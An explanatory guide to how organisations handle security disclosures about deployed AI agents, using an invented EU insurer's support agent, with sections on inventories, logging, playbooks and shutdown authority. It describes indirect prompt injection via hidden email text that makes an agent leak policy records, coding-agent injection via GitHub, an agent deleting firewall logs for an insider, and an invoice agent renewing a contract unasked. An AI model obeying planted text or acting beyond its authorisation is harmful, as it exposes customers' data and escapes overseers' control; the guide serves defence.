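# Responding to security disclosures about deployed AI agents

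## How deployed agents are built and how their flaws are disclosed

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through connected tools. Companies use agents to answer mail, query records, write code and process invoices. Like all software, agents have security flaws, and vendors, researchers and government agencies disclose new ones every month. After a disclosure, an organisation that runs the affected agent has to work out whether the flaw affects its own deployment, stop any harm, find out whether data leaked, and tell whoever is entitled to know.

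The platform vendor, the company or project that supplies the agent or the platform it runs on, does part of this work. The deploying organisation, which uses the agent with its own data and customers, does the rest. The end customers are the people or firms whose data the deploying organisation holds. For example, a hypothetical insurer in the European Union might deploy a support agent that reads customer emails, looks up policy records and sends replies.

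### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. It cannot open a mailbox by itself, so the harness does that. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines the harness as the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. At the insurer, the harness fetches a new email and passes it to the model with the standing instructions. If the model outputs a request for a policy search, the harness runs the search and returns the result. Dehghantanha's *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the agent plans, chooses a tool, runs it and updates the state until it reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

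A tool is one action the agent can call, such as searching records or sending an email. A connector is the integration that gives an agent a set of tools in another system, with credentials for that system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A connector can easily include more actions than the job needs. For example, one that lets the insurer's agent look up an address may also let it change the address. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that could previously only read.

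The agent gets into the policy system with an access token, a credential that lets software act in another system until the token expires or someone revokes it. OpenAI recommends that each agent have an identity separate from any employee's. If the insurer's agent used a clerk's login, the policy system's logs would mix the clerk's searches with the agent's, and an investigator would struggle to tell them apart.

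Memory is whatever the agent keeps between steps or conversations, such as message history, notes and intermediate results. It matters when responding to a disclosure because text that an attacker planted there can keep influencing the agent in later tasks or when it serves other users. The last part is the execution environment, which is the laptop, server or container where the agent's software runs. Its settings determine which files and networks the agent can reach. A harness may add its own restrictions, but using one does not by itself isolate the agent.

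### Who controls which part

An organisation that runs an agent on its own infrastructure controls nearly everything except the model, which is usually run by an outside provider that processes whatever text the agent sends. The organisation can stop the agent immediately and keep full logs, but it also has to install every patch itself.

If the vendor runs the agent, the vendor maintains the infrastructure and keeps each customer's data separate. The deploying organisation cannot fix a flaw in the service and sees only the logs the vendor supplies. It still decides who may use the agent, which data the agent can reach, how much authority to delegate and when a person must approve an action.

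Mixed arrangements cause the most confusion. For example, a company might rent the harness from a vendor but keep the connector to its policy records on its own servers. OpenAI states that the customer is still responsible for managing such a connector, even though a remote agent sends the requests.

| Part | Organisation runs the agent | Vendor runs the agent | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Vendor or its model provider | Vendor or its model provider |
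| Harness | Organisation | Vendor | Either |
| Execution environment | Organisation | Vendor | Split between them |
| Connectors | Organisation | Vendor operates them, organisation chooses and limits them | Whoever hosts each one |
| Stored credentials | Organisation | Vendor protects them, organisation limits what they allow | Whoever stores them protects them, organisation limits what they allow |
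| Decisions on users, data and approvals | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |

A vendor may notice an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all its customers. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a standard reference for incident response published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-61 revision 3. They add that the contract should spell out who is responsible for what, including whether the vendor may switch off a service on the customer's behalf.

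### Prompt injection

Suppose a stranger emails the insurer with an ordinary question about cover. Under the signature, in white type on a white background, the stranger adds a line telling the agent to look up every policy under a certain surname and include the details in its reply. The harness passes the whole email to the model. Language models cannot reliably separate the material they are working on from the instructions they should follow, so the agent may well run the search and send the results.

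This is prompt injection, in which text planted in content an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Some writers, including the Coalition for Secure AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), use that term only for manipulation of the model's direct input and call the emailed version indirect prompt injection. An attack using EchoLeak, a flaw researchers disclosed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, also begins with an email.

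The stranger has stolen no password and never logs in. The agent calls the search tool with its own valid token, the policy system accepts the token, and the mail tool sends the message. Every technical check passes, but no system has checked whether this search, for this correspondent, was part of the agent's job. OpenAI's guidance centres on this gap, in which a valid credential can give access to a system without settling which actions the organisation has authorised there. Dehghantanha counts this kind of attack as privilege escalation, since the attacker uses the agent's privileges to do what the attacker could not do directly.

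The gap exists even without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract.

Password resets therefore won't help responders, and the logs may contain only successful, ordinary-looking work. Requiring human approval for each reply would keep the stranger's email from fully succeeding, but by then the agent has already read the records and may have another permitted way to send them out. Filters on incoming text also help, though Dehghantanha finds them not yet reliable and advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A vendor that closes one route for planted text has therefore probably left the underlying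 weakness in place.

### The forms a disclosure takes

An advisory is a published notice that describes a flaw, the affected versions and what to do. It usually carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. That entry can contain little detail, because it needs only an identifier, a prose description and at least one public reference, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

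Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, shows how an advisory with a patch can both help and mislead. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a database entry dated 17 March, describes a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in, and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Administrators could learn the general danger from the entry, but they had to find out for themselves whether their own servers could be reached from outside or had already been broken into.

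Nine days later, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), researchers at the security firm JFrog, reported in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that several sources named the wrong version as fixed. The US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database both listed 1.8.2, and Langflow's release notes mentioned the fix. The maintainers' own advisory listed 1.9.0, which they had not yet released. The researchers ran publicly available attack code against 1.8.2, and it worked on both the standard package and the official container image. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, so anyone who had relied on upgrading to 1.8.2 was still exposed. The maintainers corrected the listed versions after JFrog alerted them.

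A service-side fix is a repair that a vendor makes on its own servers. Customers neither install nor control it. Cloud companies used to disclose these fixes only when customers had to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. That promise does not cover less severe flaws. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes the note Microsoft attached to each of a batch of critical cloud flaws: "There is no action for users of this service to take".

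That is useful information about the patch, but it does not establish whether anyone used the flaw before the repair, or how long the exposure window was (the time during which an attacker could have used the flaw against this deployment). A customer with personal data in the service may still have a lot to do.

Vendors sometimes also write to customers directly. Microsoft's *Understanding Service Health communications for Azure vulnerabilities* describes messages with an overview of the flaw, a summary of the required action and links to support. When Microsoft cannot tell exactly which resources are vulnerable, it may write to an approximate set of customers and try to include instructions for checking. A customer who receives such a message therefore has reason to check but may not be affected.

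A breach notice from a supplier means an intrusion has already happened. In the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025, for example, attackers stole access tokens from a supplier of chat agents and used them to enter its customers' systems. The customer learns that someone got in and may also learn roughly when. Early notices often leave out whose records the intruder took, because the supplier does not know yet. There may be no patch to install, and the urgent job is to revoke any credentials the supplier held.

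Sometimes the only public account comes from the person who found the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* covers attacks on coding agents in which text planted on the software-hosting site GitHub steered the agent. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the report about its Copilot agent as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid the researcher $500. Anthropic and Google also paid bounties, but none of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory. A researcher's write-up can explain the technique well to both defenders and attackers, but it lacks the vendor's list of affected versions. Because vulnerability scanners rely on CVEs, they will not flag the flaw, and people who stay on an old version may never hear of it.

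Finally, a government agency may list a flaw as exploited, and the best-known such list is CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild and a clear remedy to be listed. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot (a decoy system meant to attract attackers), but excludes scanning, security research and the existence of attack code. A listing is therefore strong evidence that real attackers are trying to exploit the flaw, which is valuable for setting priorities. US federal agencies have to act on listings under rules that CISA (2026) revised in June so that agencies fix high-risk flaws quickly and may defer lower-risk ones. An EU insurer has no such duty but can still use the list.

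These listings tend to give little help to anyone whose system has already been compromised. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026), an alert from that country's cyber agency about a later Langflow flaw, gives the affected versions, a severity score of 9.8 and the advice to update immediately, but no way to check whether an attacker got in before the update.

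For agents, a flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is also weak evidence that no one is exploiting it. The coding-agent flaws could not be listed because they had no CVE. And CISA defines exploitation as the execution of malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, which describes an instruction hidden in an email poorly, if at all.

### Vulnerability, exploitation, incident and personal data breach

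People use "vulnerability" and "exploitation" loosely, but what an organisation has to do depends on which one it is dealing with. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use, and exploitation is using it or trying to. For example, an insurer's agent has a vulnerability if hidden text in an email can steer its searches. Exploitation begins when someone sends it such an email.

Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from US law: an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. Violations of law or security policy also count, as do imminent threats of such violations. Confirmed harm is therefore not required. OpenAI uses a similar threshold for agents and includes any failure or misuse that could plausibly create an unauthorised effect. An advisory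 alone is not an incident under either definition, but an advisory together with a strange search in the agent's logs may well be.

Nelson and colleagues leave each organisation to define "data breach" under the law that applies to it. For the insurer, that law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. If the agent sends policy details to the stranger, that is a personal data breach. A breach can also happen without an attacker, for instance if the agent confuses two customers with similar names and mails one the other's file. If the agent fetches the records on the stranger's instructions but a human reviewer blocks the reply, that is plainly an incident, but it is harder to say whether it is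 also a personal data breach. That depends on whether the search counts as unauthorised access, which the insurer's lawyers would have to decide on the facts.

### The NIST response cycle

NIST's 2012 guide described incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and review. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues spread the work across six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the standing work of setting policy, knowing what the organisation runs and safeguarding it. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, including containment, which means stopping further harm before anyone has repaired the cause. Lessons from all six feed into continuous improvement as soon as people learn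 them, even during an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI adapts the scheme to AI systems. Under Identify, an organisation keeps an inventory of its models, prompts and dependencies. Under Respond, it revokes leaked keys and returns to a safe earlier version. Under Recover, it tests the system before putting it fully back into service.

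## Preparing before an advisory arrives

When an advisory arrives, someone has to work out whether the organisation runs the affected software, what that software can access and who can turn it off. This goes much faster if the organisation has already recorded these facts, kept the right logs and practised. Most of the preparation is ordinary record-keeping, though agents add some difficulties.

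### The agent inventory

OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of all agent deployments, including pilots, that lists each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. To respond to a disclosure, an organisation also needs to know the agent's version, connectors and credentials, how to switch it off, and how the work will get done while it is off.

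The record for the insurer's support agent might look like this. The insurer and all its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer customers' emails about their policies |
| Owner | Head of customer service, with a named deputy |
| Platform and version | The vendor runs and updates the harness. The insurer runs the policy connector and notes its version at each update |
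| Connectors | Mailbox; policy records |
| Credentials | The agent's own identity in each system; access tokens valid for 60 minutes |
| Reachable data | Incoming customer email; names, addresses and cover of all policyholders |
| Possible actions | Search policy records; send replies. The policy connector also offers address changes, which the insurer has disabled |
| Volume | 12,000 conversations a month |
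| Logs | Tool-call logs, 30 days |
| Off switch | The vendor's console stops the agent; the policy system's administrator revokes its access |
| Fallback | Staff answer emails from the shared mailbox |
| Vendor contact | The vendor's security address and the contract reference |

Whoever responds to an advisory will need those figures quickly. During a shutdown, the agent's 12,000 conversations a month would become about 400 extra emails a day for the customer service team. If the team cannot handle them, whoever decides on a shutdown will be tempted to leave a dangerous agent running. Because of the token lifetime, an attacker who copied a token just before the shutdown could use it for up to another hour unless someone revokes it. If the insurer keeps logs for only 30 days and learns on 1 May about a flaw dating from early March, it has no record of what the agent did in March.

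The relevant version can be hard to record because an advisory may name a component inside a product rather than the product itself. A company whose supplier built its agent with Langflow might not realise that an advisory about Langflow applies to it. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's software components, would help if the supplier provides one. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), proposes that operators also keep data on each system's models, libraries, outside services and memory, update it with every change, and match it against the CVE catalogue. The institute accepts that a list of components does not cover how a system behaves while running, so this matching would not reveal a new prompt injection technique.

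### Agents nobody registered

Employees install agents on their laptops and switch them on inside software the company already pays for, so an inventory that depends on people filling in a form will have gaps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are actually live, and refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from the registry. Refusing access is the stronger measure because an unregistered agent then fails when it tries to open the policy system, which gives its owner a reason to report it. However, this does not stop an agent that uses an employee's login.

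Security teams can look for unknown agents on devices, on the network and in cloud accounts. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, a product announcement from May 2026, describes tools for all three. Device discovery initially covered only OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves, on Windows computers. Customers in an early-access programme could see which devices ran it and block the common ways of running it. Microsoft promised to add other agents, including Claude Code, later. Its network controls can identify traffic to AI services the company has not approved. These details come from Microsoft's own account of its product.

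The insurer could also start from the data, asking the policy system's administrator for every credential used to read customer records in the past month and then tracing each one to a person or a registered agent. This takes some patience but works wherever the agent was built.

Commercial registries cover their own makers' platforms best. The registry AWS (2026) released in August automatically detects agents that use AgentCore, its agent-hosting service. Someone has to add other agents by hand or from a web address. Microsoft's registry automatically includes agents built with three Microsoft tools, according to the company's *Connect existing agents*. It can also import agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. In June 2026 that import was still a preview feature that an administrator had to run manually, so an agent created after one import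 would be missing until the next. Microsoft promised scheduled imports in a future release.

Coverage is also incomplete within Microsoft's own products. Microsoft shows unpublished drafts only if they were built in Copilot Studio, and it warns that totals can differ slightly between the registry and the usage statistics. Agents with a blank platform field are listed under "Other", which makes them harder to find when an advisory names the platform. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence* explains that some older identity blueprints, the templates from which agents get their identities, may not appear until someone registers them. The registry does flag agents that have no owner. No scan can discover the fallback, so a person still has to record it.

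The import also creates a credential that belongs in the inventory, because anyone who stole it could do much more than list the agents. For Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft asks for an access key with permission to run and delete agents, and for Databricks, an account with administrator access to the workspace.

### Getting advisories to the right person

Vendors send notices to the address the customer supplied, which may belong to a purchasing manager or to someone who has left. A shared security mailbox avoids this problem if somebody reads it every day and the organisation gives the address to every vendor in its inventory. The Coalition for Secure AI lists vendor alerts, internal reports and user complaints as intake channels, and all of these can go to the same mailbox.

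A policyholder who receives a stranger's file may notice the flaw before the vendor does, but she will probably write to the insurer's customer service address, where the agent answers. The insurer needs a rule outside the agent that sends such complaints to a person.

The mailbox should also receive each vendor's security feed, the advisories for any open-source components, and updates to lists of exploited vulnerabilities such as CISA's. These feeds also carry a lot of material that needs no urgent action. In May, for example, CISA (2026) used its Cybersecurity Advisories mailing list to announce the six-agency guidance on agents, which is useful but describes no flaw that needs immediate patching. The person who reads the mailbox therefore needs to check each notice against the inventory of products and components the organisation uses. The division of roles determines who reads the mailbox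 and whom they call.

Feeds and automated matching will miss flaws that only a researcher has published, as happened with the coding agents on GitHub. To catch these, someone has to search security news regularly for the product names in the inventory. The AI Safety Institute has proposed that organisations share vulnerabilities, early signs of trouble and countermeasures through a future early-warning network.

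Contracts can fill some of the remaining gaps by setting notice periods as well as dividing responsibilities. The Coalition for Secure AI doesn't suggest any notice periods, so the insurer has to negotiate its own. A useful clause would start the notice period when the vendor confirms a flaw or an intrusion, without waiting for the investigation to finish. It would also cover service-side fixes and leave the insurer enough time to meet its statutory deadlines.

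A second clause should specify which logs the vendor keeps, for how long, how quickly it hands them over, and whether it will preserve them on request before they expire. Small customers may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but they can at least record those terms in the inventory and keep better logs on the systems they control, such as the policy connector.

### What to log and for how long

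People investigating a hijacked agent need detail that a normal application log may lack. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre publishes a list of what to record for systems built on language models. The table combines that list with items from OpenAI and the Coalition for Secure AI.

| What to log | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|
| Who or what started the task, which agent acted, and a session identifier | Which events in different systems belong together |
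| The prompt, or a reference to the email or document | Where planted instructions came in |
| Versions of the model and its standing instructions | Which rules the agent had at the time |
| Identifiers of the records retrieved, and any access the system refused | Whose data the agent read |
| Each tool call, with its parameters, target, approval, result and size of data returned | What the agent did |
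| The output and where it went | What left the organisation |
| Changes to connectors, permissions, models and keys | When the exposure window opened or closed |

The size of the returned data can reveal an unusual search before anyone has read any emails. For example, if a policy search normally returns one record, a search that returned hundreds stands out.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises that agents should have no write access to these logs. Its guidance includes a scenario in which a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Directorate also calls for tool-use logs that people can read, and acknowledges that agents' long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs that are hard to extract useful information from.

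Guidance is less settled on how long to keep the logs. The Coalition for Secure AI advises setting retention goals when designing the system, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre asks for logs to be kept long enough to investigate, but neither gives a number of days. In principle, the logs should cover the time a flaw might have existed before its disclosure, plus some time for the investigation. That suggests keeping basic tool-call records for months, so the insurer's 30 days looks too short.

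Keeping the full text of prompts for months is harder to justify. Customers' emails to an insurer can contain bank details and accounts of illnesses. Copying them into a log creates a second set of sensitive data that could leak, and the General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decision records that reviewers need, and as little of the content as possible.

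The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing either redacted text or a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. An investigator who has a copy of a malicious email can compute its hash and check whether the agent received exactly that message. But changing one character changes the hash, and an investigator can't recover an unknown attack from its hash. Hashes are therefore of little use when an advisory describes a technique but doesn't include the attacker's exact text.

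Keeping too few records can leave investigators unable to tell what an agent did. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a model may give different outputs for the same input, so investigators cannot simply rerun the agent and need the original output.

The insurer can avoid much of this conflict because its mail system already holds the emails and replies. The agent's log can store message identifiers and keep full text only for material that exists nowhere else, such as the model's intermediate outputs. The insurer could delete that text fairly soon and keep the identifiers and tool-call records longer. This works only if the mailbox keeps messages at least as long as the log keeps their identifiers.

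### Playbooks

A playbook is a written procedure for one kind of incident. The framework that the Coalition for Secure AI published in October 2025 gives each playbook six parts. Suppose the insurer writes one for an advisory about prompt injection through email:

- **Incident type:** a description of the problem, here hidden text in a customer's email that steers the agent.
- **Detection:** the alerts and reporting channels that reveal it, including the advisory itself and any search that returns unusually many records.
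- **Triage and severity:** criteria for judging how serious it is, and the people to notify.
- **Containment steps:** a checklist of immediate actions, such as stopping replies, blocking policy searches and revoking tokens.
- **Eradication and recovery procedures:** the technical steps for removing the cause and restoring the agent.
- **Communication plan:** message templates that lawyers and managers have approved in advance.

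The framework also includes sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format for security procedures that software can carry out. The sample for prompt injection scans user input, retrieved documents and agent settings for known attack patterns. Depending on where it finds one, it suspends the user's session, filters the document or takes the agent offline, then alerts the security team and logs the incident. If the scan finds nothing, the procedure ends.

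The sample playbook starts from a scanner's finding, which is a poor fit for disclosures because a new advisory may describe an attack that the scanner cannot recognise. The playbook also has no step for revoking the agent's access tokens. An organisation can borrow its structure, but should start the response when a relevant advisory arrives, whatever the scanner found.

Japan's AI Safety Institute proposed a response system in January 2026, but so far it is only a concept, with guides and procedures to follow. It rates an organisation on observability (how well people can follow the AI system's decisions and data flows) and controllability (how precisely they can limit the system's effects). Without controllability, people can recognise a problem but not intervene, and without observability, they cannot identify the cause and tend to shut down too much. For example, if a flaw were older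 than the insurer's logs, the insurer could stop the agent but might have to treat every policyholder's record as possibly exposed.

The two approaches are mostly compatible. A team can write its procedures in the Coalition's format and use the institute's two measures to check whether it could carry them out. The institute also proposes a register of the containment measures available for each system, so that responders can isolate one module or outside service and leave the rest running. The insurer could add this to its inventory.

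They differ more on automation. The institute envisions an "AI as an Incident Judge" that infers an incident's cause and selects the least containment that would be sufficient, which the system then applies automatically. OpenAI would automate only limited actions that people have approved in advance, and would leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human responders. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in investigations. This objection is strong for prompt injection, because an AI judge that reads the logs will also read the attacker's instructions. The institute supports its idea with hypothetical scenarios and reports no trials, so OpenAI's more cautious approach seems right for now.

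### Exercises

OpenAI recommends two drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, one with a compromised capability and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario, and hands-on drills in which they analyse logs, test containment and measure response times.

To rehearse a compromised capability, the insurer's exercise leader might announce that the latest update to the policy connector contains malicious code. The team then has to name every agent that uses the connector, the credentials the connector held and the person who can disable it, using only the inventory. If anyone has to phone a colleague for an answer, the team should add that answer to the inventory.

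The data-transfer drill needs a test copy of the agent and some fake policyholders. A tester sends the agent an email with hidden instructions to include a fake policyholder's details in its reply. The team notes whether anything blocked the reply and whether an alert fired. Then someone who did not design the attack tries to work out from the logs which record the agent read and whether that record left the company.

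If the model ignores the hidden text, that is a good result, but the other safeguards remain untested. The tester should then submit the forbidden tool call directly, as if the model had requested it, and check whether those safeguards block it.

The off switch needs a timed test that starts when the on-call person receives a mock advisory and ends when the policy system is rejecting the agent's requests and staff have begun answering the mail. OpenAI warns that ending a task may not invalidate a token already issued, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. The tester should therefore save a token before the shutdown and try it afterwards. If the insurer has stopped the agent but not revoked its access, the console may show a shutdown after five minutes while the saved token works for most of an hour. The test is worth running once at a weekend, when the usual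 people are away.

### How ready organisations are

Few organisations seem to run such tests. For its 2026 AI Pulse Poll, the professional association ISACA asked more than 3,400 people worldwide who work in IT audit, security and privacy how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. In early results released in March, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% said it would take longer (ISACA, 2026). Only 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

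ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% reported a documented process that their organisation tests regularly.

European respondents gave similar answers. Of the 681 surveyed, 59% did not know how long a halt would take and 21% said they could manage it within half an hour, according to Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*.

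The poll measures what individuals know or believe. A privacy officer may not know how long a shutdown takes at a company whose operations team practises it every month, so the poll could make organisations look less prepared than they are. It could also make them look more prepared, because ISACA did not check whether the 32% who believed an hour would be enough were right. The questions covered AI systems in general, not only agents. ISACA sells AI training and credentials, though not security software, so it has some interest in worrying results. Even so, many of the people whose work includes managing these risks would have to ask someone else how to stop the system, which takes time during an incident.

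## Who reviews advisories, who decides and who is told inside the organisation

A fifth of the respondents to ISACA's global poll did not know who was accountable for AI applications, and 28% named board-level executives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don't Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack*. A board member may be accountable for a company's use of AI, but someone else has to switch off the agent outside working hours. A comment ISACA published with the results suggests a useful test, which is that an organisation should be able to say quickly who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast.

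An EU insurer also has a legal reason to settle this, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms in the EU manage IT risk. The relevant provision, reproduced in Grace GRC's *Article 17*, requires firms to assign roles for different types of IT incident and to plan how they will communicate with staff. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, adds that firms should make sure staff know these roles. Each firm still has to decide who may disable an agent.

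### The reviewers

If a new advisory seems to match the inventory, the person who reads the security mailbox needs help from colleagues who know different parts of the system and the business. At the invented insurer, these colleagues would contribute the following.

| Reviewer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability management | Confirms that the advisory is genuine, compares the affected versions with the inventory, and follows the fix until it is in place |
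| The agent's owner | Explains what work the agent is doing and what a shutdown would cost |
| The engineer who knows the connectors | Works out whether an attacker could use the flaw in the insurer's configuration |
| Identity team | Lists the agent's credentials and revokes them |
| Privacy | Assesses whether the flaw puts personal data at risk and how data protection law applies |
| Legal | Advises on liability, contracts and duties to notify |
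| Customer support | Answers the mail while the agent is off, and passes on complaints that may be signs of an attack |
| Communications | Writes messages to staff and prepares public statements |

The first three can together dismiss many advisories, for example because the insurer doesn't use the affected connector. They should bring in the others as soon as they cannot rule out the flaw. ERMProtect's *Aligning Your Incident Response Plan with NIST SP 800-61 Rev 3*, a consultancy's reading of the NIST guide, warns that organisations lose time when they involve legal, privacy and communications staff only after an incident has begun.

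The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a similar team, with data scientists and AI engineers but no identity specialist. That mix suits a company that trains its own models. The insurer rents its model and can change little about it, so it needs someone who can revoke tokens much more than it needs a data scientist. In a small company, one IT administrator may fill half of these roles, and the plan should name someone outside the company to cover the administrator's holidays.

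Employees who use an agent belong in the process too. Black Hills Information Security's training slides, *IR in AI* (2026), describe users as a vulnerability, because they can quickly connect an organisation to new AI tools, but also as key to detecting and responding to incidents. A clerk who reads the agent's replies every day may be the first to notice one that looks wrong.

### Who may take the agent offline

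The Coalition for Secure AI offers an example of how to divide responsibilities, which it expects organisations to adapt:

| Activity | Incident commander | AI/ML engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
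| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Post-mortem report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The accountable person makes the decision and answers for it, while the responsible person does the work. Consulted people give advice, and informed people only need to be told what is happening. For example, the incident commander, who leads the response, decides to take the model offline, and the engineer does it. Lawyers can advise on that decision but cannot veto it.

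In a blog post on AI incident response, Microsoft describes the commander as someone who brings together what the specialists know and whose decision-making authority is clear to everyone, so the commander need not be the best engineer. Cloudflare likewise ran its response to the Salesloft Drift breach under a single command structure with four workstreams.

The insurer would have to change the table's "Take model offline" row, because its model runs on someone else's servers. The row should instead cover stopping the agent, disabling a connector and revoking tokens. The table also needs columns for the agent's owner, the identity team and customer support. It needs a row for turning the agent back on too, since the Coalition recommends elsewhere in its framework that leaders approve key stages of recovery.

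Consulting lawyers is a problem if the commander has to wait for them. They may have good reason to raise concerns, for instance that a shutdown could destroy evidence or breach a contract. The insurer can get most of that advice beforehand by asking its lawyers to review the shutdown procedure when the team writes it.

### An advisory that arrives at night

Suppose the vendor's advisory reaches the insurer at 02:00 on a Tuesday. It describes a way to steer the support agent with hidden text in an email, and attack code is already public. The duty engineer finds the agent in the inventory. The agent's owner, the head of customer service, is on a flight, the deputy doesn't answer the phone, and the office doesn't open until 08:00.

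Under the Coalition's table, the engineer may do the work, but an incident commander must decide on it. If no commander is on call, the agent keeps running for six hours. At 400 conversations a day, spread evenly, it would answer about 100 emails in that time, and an attacker could send as many more as the mailbox accepts.

The insurer should authorise the duty engineer in advance to stop this agent, because waiting is clearly the greater risk. If the advisory applies and the agent keeps running, strangers may receive policyholders' details, which nobody can take back. If the advisory turns out not to apply, stopping the agent only makes about 100 customers wait until morning for a reply.

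Managers have some good reasons to keep the decision themselves. They may know something an engineer doesn't, such as that a storm has just hit and thousands of customers are trying to report damage. An engineer who isn't responsible for the service may also switch it off too readily, which is the kind of excessive shutdown the AI Safety Institute worries about. And a fake advisory could trick a nervous engineer into shutting down a healthy system.

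These are good reasons to set limits on the authority, but they don't justify waiting for a manager who is asleep. The owner can weigh the business costs beforehand and approve a smaller measure where a full stop would do serious harm. For example, an agent that arranges roadside assistance could keep taking requests while a person approves each action. The insurer's standing authority, invented like the rest of the example, might read:

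> The duty engineer may stop the support agent, disable its connectors and revoke its access without further approval if (1) an advisory confirmed through the vendor's own website or telephone line appears to apply to the agent and describes a way for outsiders to control it or obtain data, or (2) the logs show the agent doing something outside its job. The engineer must save the logs first if this takes no more than five minutes, record the reasons, and then telephone the incident commander and the owner or deputy. The engineer may not delete anything or restart the agent. The incident commander and the owner decide together when to restart it, and they need an executive board member's approval if customer data may have leaked.

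One person can therefore stop the agent, but restarting it takes at least two. The rule should also protect an engineer who acts in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Microsoft argues that an unnecessary escalation does little harm compared with a late one, and that nobody should expect a penalty for raising the alarm early. If the insurer reprimands someone for a false alarm, the next duty engineer will probably wait for the owner.

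Some organisations go further and let software stop the agent automatically. *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, an online guide, quotes a recommendation from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for "pre-authorized automatic containment responses" to the most severe kinds of incident. The guide interprets this as a button that any on-call engineer can press, but an automatic response doesn't need a person to trigger it. The guide also notes that the agent may have work in progress when it stops, which someone has to pause or hand to staff. At the insurer, the duty engineer would leave the morning shift a list of emails the agent hadn't finished answering.

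The engineer also needs the technical rights to do all this. For example, the "kill switch" in the identity company Okta's agent product is manual. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and its authorisation server, and then revoke any tokens already issued. A duty engineer without administrator rights could not do this, even with standing authority.

If every duty engineer had full control of the identity system, anyone who took over one of their accounts could enter many other systems. The insurer could instead create a role that can only disable agents and revoke their tokens. If its identity product doesn't support such a narrow role, a member of the identity team has to be on call as well.

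### Internal messages in order

The duty engineer first alerts the people who have to act. The engineer phones the incident commander, because an email may go unread until morning, and posts a short note in the incident channel. The note includes the agent's name, a link to the advisory, what the engineer has switched off and what is still running. The commander then calls the other reviewers as needed.

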